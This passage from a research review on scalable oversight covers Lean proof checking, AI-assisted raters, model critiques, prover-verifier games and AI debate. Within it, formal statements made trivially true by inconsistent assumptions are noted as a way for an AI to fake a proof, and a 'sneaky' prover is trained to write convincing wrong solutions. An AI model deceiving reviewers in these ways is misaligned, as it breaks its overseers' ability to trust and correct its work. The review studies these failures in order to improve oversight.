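Formal proof checking is the most complete form of step grading. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every inference. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), AI has now made it possible for mathematicians to check their own papers this way, using Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already verified in Lean. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is believable, so the checker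 has no belief bias. Its guarantee depends on a small core program, the kernel. The kernel can have bugs, and programmers found one in 2026, but it is far easier to examine than all the proofs that rely on it.

A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the mathematician meant. A machine-checked proof "can still certify the wrong theorem" (*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*). Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A plausible-looking Lean version uses natural numbers instead, which include zero in Lean. This version is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

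That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes the theorem true but trivial is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version requires $n$ to be at least 3 and also at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean would accept a very short proof. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentioned inconsistent assumptions like these as a simple way for an AI to make a proof look believable when it isn't, though he added that such tricks had been rare.

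Authors can also add axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Rute saw some use for them, such as replacing an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thought that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Like the random-host answer, an argument from a false axiom may reach a wrong conclusion even though every step is valid.

Mismatches between a paper and its code do happen in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The headline result of one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper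 came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

Comparing a formal statement with the original is usually easy for an expert, and much less work than checking the proof. But some formal statements are very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what is already in the Mathlib library.

The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines in a library written by AI. The Xena post says that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and that the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against some mistakes, such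 as a faulty definition that left a group off the list, because the theorem would then have been false and the proof would have failed. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because the theorem would then claim less than mathematicians think, and a proof of it would still pass.

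## Does assistance make raters more accurate or only more confident?

Most answers raters see are not formal proofs that a computer can check. Developers can instead give raters help from an AI model, such as evidence, criticism or a solution written to be easy to check. Some kinds of help have made raters more accurate, but others have mainly led them to agree with the model more often, even when it is wrong.

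### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer and argument by a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a last estimate. The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

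Half the participants also received six research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of *klaku*, the word one option used for "cry".

This guidance did not help. Participants who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and always agreeing with the model would have scored 75%. The paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also describes ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and got 73% right. This group was small and not part of the randomised experiment, but its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers.

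Scores also varied less among people who had seen those answers. The standard deviation was 4 points in the group that saw them without guidance, compared with 12 points among the ten unassisted people. If each participant in that group had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. The smaller figure suggests that participants tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if they were mostly following the model. A majority vote among them would therefore remove few of their errors.

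Participants became more confident in the model's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But the guidance slightly reduced the rise for right answers, which participants should have trusted, and did not reduce it for wrong ones.

Many participants took finding nothing that contradicted the AI's answer as support for it. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The model's guidance contributed to this. For the 12 questions that the model got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions it provided were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

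Paying for correct answers didn't solve the problem either. The first 67 participants received a fixed payment per question, and those with guidance did slightly worse than those without. The other 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Research still raised these participants' confidence in wrong answers.

### Should their confidence have risen?

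A rater can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a rater starts out 75% sure that the model's answer is right, and research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. By Bayes' theorem, the rater should be 83% sure after finding no contradiction and 27% sure after finding one. Since research turns up no contradiction for 60% of wrong answers, the rater becomes more confident in most of them.

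Across all the wrong answers, however, this rater's average confidence falls from 75% to about 60%. More generally, if raters know how often their research would expose a wrong answer and weigh what they find correctly, the research cannot raise their average confidence in wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues found that average confidence in wrong answers rose, so sensible trust in the model does not fully explain the result. They attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This resembles belief bias, except that the belief came from the model. There were only 12 wrong answers, though, and the easiest information to find on those questions may happen to be misleading. Participants may also have given too little weight to the model's track record at first and made up for it later.

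### Why open consultancy is the baseline to beat

Participants without guidance were in open consultancy, because the model had chosen its own answer. In ordinary consultancy, experimenters assign the model a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right 50% of the time.

If a new scheme helps judges reach 65% accuracy, it beats the 50% they would get by always agreeing with the consultant in ordinary consultancy. But if the model's own choices are right 75% of the time, a developer would get more correct answers by accepting them all without a judge. Outside experiments, judges also often know or can guess which answer the model favours. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a supervision scheme had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

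Their version of open consultancy may even have been too easy to beat. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, used it to mean a model trained to convince judges that its chosen answer is right, but the model in this experiment had no such training.

A judge's overall accuracy may not show whether their feedback is useful for training. A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time is 75% accurate, but gives right and wrong answers the same grade. A judge who accepts 80% of the same model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones is also 75% accurate, but 86% of the answers they accept are right, so training on those answers would favour correct ones. Studies therefore need to report judges' accuracy when the model is wrong as well as their overall accuracy.

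### Talking to the model

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people chat with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. Each person answered four questions on the same subjects and typically spent about seven minutes on each. They were right 55% of the time before the conversations and 69% of the time afterwards, still significantly below the model's own 75%.

That figure is for the half who only chatted. The other half, who first read model-written arguments for both answers, got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy. They did better than the chat-only group when the model's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

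The extended version examines 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or both. Looking for contradictions does test an argument, but it would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

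*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, was more encouraging. It used a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts, whose answers provide the final check. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions and questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each story question. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model, now long obsolete.

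| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 57% | 49% |
| Accuracy of model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Accuracy of people with model | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence of people alone | 54% | 38% |
| Confidence of people with model | 80% | 75% |

Here accuracy and confidence rose together. People using the model were slightly overconfident on the exam questions and slightly underconfident on the story questions. But the results for each task come from only four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person who had outscored the model without its help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Raters can't learn this way when they supervise a model on questions without known answers.

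Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. This suggests that participants answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole result. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 57% right. If the same person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score becomes

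$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

The participants scored this, and it doesn't require them to judge any arguments. However, the evidence for the strategy is only a correlation, and hard questions could lead to both long conversations and wrong answers.

The strategy fits the story questions less well. Longer conversations were not associated with wrong answers on those questions, and the same calculation predicts 72%, not 77%. Participants said they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story, which let them check its claims without reading everything. That method could still work with a better model if the text contains the evidence, whereas deferring on unfamiliar questions adds nothing once the model has all the rater's knowledge.

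### Evidence without a verdict

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer can let each handle the cases it judges better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from replies by its Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

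On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human votes for these sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. Accuracy on the 280 sentences improved significantly only when raters saw a list of search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Individual raters with this help got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% for those without help. When raters saw the verdict and the reasoning together, they did much better if the AI was right and significantly worse if it was wrong.

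Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who had seen only the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combination reached 90.3% when the raters had no help, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence as well made them less accurate. In this study, evidence helped raters judge conclusions for a time, but they never graded the AI's arguments.

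### Help that spreads the model's mistakes

A larger study that Jain helped lead found less benefit. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, attempts at deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. For each item, they took the most common answer from a panel of three people. Without help, the panels were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two answers to use could have reached 78%.

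The study tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, a Gemini model divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The table compares these results with Jain's. The Jain rows are for individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences, while the other rows are for panels of three. Some of the figures for cases where the model was right follow from the study's other results.

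| Study and help | Accuracy when model is right | Accuracy when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain: no help | 71% | 62% |
| Jain: search results and evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Shi: no help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 37% |
| Shi: three possible answers from Sonnet | 84% | 21% |
| Shi: no help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36% |
| Shi: partly completed task from Gemini | 89% | 22% |

In Shi's study, assistance hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. But people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. Showing them alternatives did not prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another option was right, raters who picked a listed option chose the right one only 11% of the time. On a set of cultural questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts it gave people, so they were mostly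 reviewing its work.

Help also made panels more likely to approve unsafe plans. They correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the three answers, and 84.9% with the partly completed tasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish that the help caused these changes. The assistants also had no web search, while the comparison models could search on two of the eight datasets. This difference may explain part of a 26-point drop in accuracy on one set of factual questions, but it cannot explain the results on unsafe plans, which didn't involve search.

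Choosing between the human and AI answers didn't help either. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and confidence measure, even the rules that did best on the test data for each combination were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. Given a random pair of answers, one right and one wrong, Sonnet reported more confidence in the right one only 73% of the time. Agreement within human panels was higher for the right one only 64% of the time.

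Jain's team may have had a better measure of confidence, since they based it on 50 attempts at each sentence. They also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so their result looks somewhat better than it would on new data.

### Critiques written by models

A critique gives the rater a specific claim to check, for example, that a summary leaves out a character or that a program fails on an empty list. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques of text summaries. Raters looked for as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human author had deliberately hidden.

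Raters found the hidden flaws 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also checked the raters' criticisms, and judged 71% valid with help and 73% without. Raters were therefore almost as careful when accepting the model's suggestions as when criticising summaries on their own. But they listed more criticisms in total with help, so they also listed more invalid ones.

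Critiques made raters more critical of the answers. They reported flaws in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Critiques also helped raters judge specific faults, which is closer to judging an argument than reaching a correct verdict is. But the raters were judging summaries rather than arguments for a disputed conclusion, and the study didn't test raters who already believed a false conclusion.

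Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI models to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models found more bugs than paid reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". A developer wouldn't see such false positives from the ratings alone.

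The critics also invented bugs, which could persuade a rater to reject a good answer. Teams of people and a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones, so people helped mainly by filtering out bad criticism.

A model may also recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones with their ability to write critiques, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models. A rater who receives only a verdict from such a model has no explanation to check, and can only decide whether to trust it.

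### Naming the actual flaw

Raters can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason, and most studies of supervision would count this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* can be used to test for this mistake. It contains five collections of long solutions on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and several specialist subjects, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Models had to determine whether each solution was flawed and, if so, identify the flaw. Another model then compared the identified flaw with the experts' notes.

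Some models could do the first task but not the second. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at saying what the flaw was. These are the shares of flaws that the best model and human experts identified in other material:

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
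| False sentences in answers about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Arguments that reach a wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach a right verdict on a program for bad reasons | 40% | 26% |

The medical expert figure comes from one clinician, while the surgery figure is a majority vote of three. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may find more flaws.

The last row shows the same problem as the pooled-doors answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. Readers may stop looking for a flaw once they see the verdict is correct. The low figure for experts also reflects disagreement about what the main flaw was, so it doesn't mean they missed three quarters of the mistakes. Still, a critic that is good at exposing false conclusions may be much less useful for judging the arguments behind true ones.

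### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Developers can also train the model to write answers that need less help to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and repeated the process.

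As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging solutions from the helpful prover, which was trained to be correct, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore did not give them a general defence against persuasive mistakes. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, though its solutions were easier to check.

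A checkable solution to the Monty Hall problem might use counts instead of probabilities. It could describe 300 games in which the contestant picks door A and the prize is behind each door 100 times. The host opens door C in 50 of the games where the prize is behind A, in all 100 where it is behind B, and in none where it is behind C. Door C is open in 150 games, and the prize is behind B in 100 of them. A rater who expects the answer to be one half can check every number without knowing Bayes' theorem, which helps the rater judge the argument itself. Someone who misread the host's rule would still reject the count of 50 or 100.

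Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to decide which solutions to reward, and they leave training with few or no known answers to future work. This is a serious limit, because developers need human judgement most when there is no key. Developers could train on problems with known answers and hope that the resulting style carries over to other questions. *FindTheFlaws* suggests checking whether a helpful prover starts to rely on bad arguments as problems get harder, because a count of correct verdicts would not show this change.

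### Waiting for the consequences

Raters often judge advice before anyone knows how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) show evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice, and train the model on those ratings. For example, a user who likes a confident product recommendation might rate it lower after seeing that the product lacks a feature they need.

In simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, this produced advice that served users better than training on their immediate reactions did, and users remained highly satisfied. Liang and colleagues warn that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

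Outcomes can correct a mistake that all raters share. Suppose a model advises a Monty Hall contestant to switch doors, and every rater believes that switching makes no difference. If each rater watches a separate game and approves the advice only when it wins, about two thirds of them will approve. The others will penalise good advice because of bad luck, but these errors are random, so a majority of 101 such raters will approve the advice more than 99.9% of the time.

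Showing raters a simulated outcome helps them judge the conclusion but gives them no information about the argument. The host-rule and pooled-doors answers both recommend switching, so they would get the same ratings. A faulty simulation can also mislead raters. If the simulated host opened one of the other doors at random, and the simulator discarded games that revealed the prize, switching would win half the time, which would appear to confirm the raters' mistaken belief.

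## Does debate correct judges who start out wrong?

Debate gives the judge reasons to reject an answer as well as reasons to accept it. In two studies that recorded people's answers beforehand, between a third and a half of those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one after a debate. People corrected wrong answers about as often after hearing a single model argue for an answer picked at random. Debate did better overall because fewer people abandoned right answers.

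### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge unaided. A debate has four stages:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.

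Debate is a zero-sum game between two models, and training rewards each for winning. In the paper's example, the models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion could change after each statement, so the debate should continue until neither side expects to change it again.

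The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, telling the truth should be a model's best way to win. Irving and his co-authors say experiments are needed to determine whether it holds in a given setting.

A debate can be short because it follows only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose Alice says there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and says 15 and 11. Bob disputes the 11, so she splits that count the same way. After at most seven splits they disagree about a single number, perhaps 91, and the judge can check that it is 7 × 13. A range of a million numbers would take at most 20 splits.

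Now suppose Alice gives the right total of 25 but divides it wrongly, into 14 and 11. Bob can still win by exposing the mistake. Under these rules the verdict is about the argument, so it is good evidence about the answer only if a model with the right answer can also defend it at every step.

Irving and colleagues recognised that belief bias could make debate fail. If one model, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other model, Bob, may need a premise that both models accept but the judge doesn't to rebut it. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly.

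In the Monty Hall problem, most of Wilcox's control group already believed something about the host that contradicted their answer of one half. A model defending "two thirds" could start from that belief. If a judge had misread the rules, the model would have to quote the rules.

In an early test, debate removed much of the judge's random error, and most of the error that remained was systematic. The judge was an image-recognition program that correctly named a handwritten digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels. When two debaters took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. The program's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful false claims were mostly that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules probably caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that were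 part of the digit, and a blank pixel is the best evidence against an 8.

### Judges who had not read the story

The first successful experiments with people tested judges who lacked information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters, mostly from a university debating team, could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one expert argued for a randomly assigned answer.

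These judges started out uninformed rather than mistaken. In 91% of the debates, they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate and consultancy gave similar results.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the texts from the judge, but used AI debaters. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text too. Some of that advantage therefore comes from bringing evidence to the judge's attention.

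*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judges with AI models and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

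### Strong opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, debated for three rounds using scientific sources, and the judges could question them. The researchers also ran consultancies for comparison.

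| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, measured as final accuracy after debate minus final accuracy after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The mainstream figure is larger because consultancy lowered those judges' accuracy. The sceptics' 4.7 points could be due to chance.

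The sceptics were also right about the individual claims almost as often as the mainstream judges, so we learn little about mistaken judges by comparing the two groups. The results by confidence are more useful. After a debate, judges corrected a third of the wrong answers they had given with at least 70% confidence. After a consultancy, the figure was 42%, although that difference could also be due to chance.

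Debate gave judges a more realistic idea of how often they were right than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared distance between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, so the judges' confidence was barely informative after a debate and misleading after a consultancy.

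### A study with false beliefs built in

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that they expected few people to know well, and balanced their groups so that about half the judges held a false belief about the topic. For example, participants first said whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific claims: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or that it funded research and concluded such flights were not viable. The false specific claim was always consistent with the false general belief.

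Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then debated the specific claims over three rounds. Each participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence them.

| Belief about the topic | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True (47 people) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False (45 people) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The starting accuracy of 41.3% is below 50% because the design included nearly half the judges holding a false belief that pointed to the wrong answer, so it does not measure how much the public knows about these subjects. The overall rise in accuracy was statistically significant, but the rise within each group was not. Judges with false beliefs remained below 50% in every version of the experiment.

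In a separate group of 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% before consultancy to 48.8% after, a drop that could be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate. People with false beliefs started at 20% accuracy in the debate group but at 30% to 38% in the other groups. If the debate group started unusually low by chance, its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat anyway. Another 232 people read a debate in the same way before discussing it with others. With them included, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% across 324 people.

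The researchers also tested whether a debate helped people answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the new one afterwards. That is encouraging, but accuracy on the new question was not significantly better than guessing.

The questions may have been easier to debate than the ones developers most need help with. They concerned single facts, and the researchers required each debater to defend the matching general belief. The model defending the false claim about supersonic flight therefore had to deny that a working supersonic airliner existed, and its opponent could name Concorde. No outside experts checked the statements, and some are open to dispute. For example, the researchers counted people as mistaken if they thought nobody had yet 3D-printed a human organ, which is defensible if an organ has to work like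 a natural one.

### Changing wrong answers and keeping right ones

Debate can correct judges who start out wrong and mislead judges who start out right, and average accuracy combines both. Both papers report enough about changed answers to separate the two effects. The figures for Rahman's study cover only the mainstream judges, while the debate figures for Carro's cover all 324 people.

| Study and format | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
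|---|---|---|
| Rahman: debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman: consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Carro: debate | 35% | 16% |
| Carro: consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did not correct mistaken judges noticeably more often than consultancy in either study. Its advantage was that far fewer judges abandoned right answers. Half the consultants argued for the truth, and in Rahman's study they corrected 75% of the judges who started out wrong. Consultants arguing for a falsehood misled 51% of the judges who started out right. Both effects are weaker in a debate because the judge always hears from both sides.

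This also means the comparison depends on how often the consultant is right. I calculate from the same figures that a model in open consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy if it chose the right answer about 70% of the time and was as persuasive as the assigned consultants.

### Voting after a debate

Debate can help a majority vote even if it corrects only a minority of mistaken judges. In Carro's study, 84% of judges who started with the right answer kept it after a debate, and 35% of the others adopted it. At those rates, if 40% of judges start out right, about 55% are right after the debate, and a vote among many independent judges would probably choose the right answer. But if only 20% start out right, about 45% are right after the debate, and adding more judges makes a wrong verdict more likely. The rates will differ from question to question, and they may be worst for the most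 convincing misconceptions.

Carro and colleagues simulated group voting by sorting 216 existing individual responses into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The weighted vote had the highest accuracy of any method tested with people, but it was right in only two more of the 72 groups than an ordinary majority vote after the debate. In groups where most members held true beliefs about the topic, accuracy rose from 72% to 86%. Where most held false beliefs, it rose from 19% to 44%, so the weighted vote still usually chose the wrong answer.

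Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

Talking to other judges did not make people more accurate. In one condition, 127 people discussed the debate in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

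### Does the better argument win?

The judges in these two studies had to say which answer was true, so they could reasonably think one side had argued better and still choose the other side's answer. Suppose a judge is 95% sure of a false answer (odds of 19 to 1), and a debate provides evidence that should divide those odds by 6. The judge should now be 76% sure of the false answer, and will still vote for it.

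A developer who sees only the judge's vote would conclude that the debate had failed. If the developer also asks the judge for a probability before and after the debate, they can recover the factor of 6, which is closer to a grade for the arguments. This works only if the judge updates sensibly, and belief bias could reduce the factor before the judge reports anything.

Winning a debate is also a poor measure of argument quality when the question has no right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 questions of opinion, many of them moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they had consistently favoured beforehand. Yet when another AI model compared arguments from the same debater, it tended to rate those that went against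 the debater's own position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The judge also favoured whichever model spoke second when the debaters took turns.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 369 human judges. Changing how one side presented its case shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

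### AI models as judges

Developers can't pay people to judge every debate in a large training run, so they would need AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues found that these were less reliable than people at revising false beliefs. The models already knew most of the facts, so the researchers instructed some of them to take on a true or false belief about each topic. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

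| Assigned belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate moved this judge slightly further towards the belief it started with, although the changes were small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, rising from 4% to 20% when it had a false belief. However, an assigned belief may not behave like a real one. The models had to answer from an assigned perspective but revise it if they met strong reasons, and they may differ in how they balance these two instructions.

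Debate also had mixed results when the researchers assigned no belief. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%.

Increasing the number of AI judges on a panel from three to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. When judges discussed a debate without having to agree, those in the minority changed their answers three times as often as those in the majority. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas. Because both varied, the study can't show which mattered.

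### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps an AI judge that can see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued its case. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic.

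The judges' score is macro-F1, which averages one F1 score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows the gain from debate and how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem for themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
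|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

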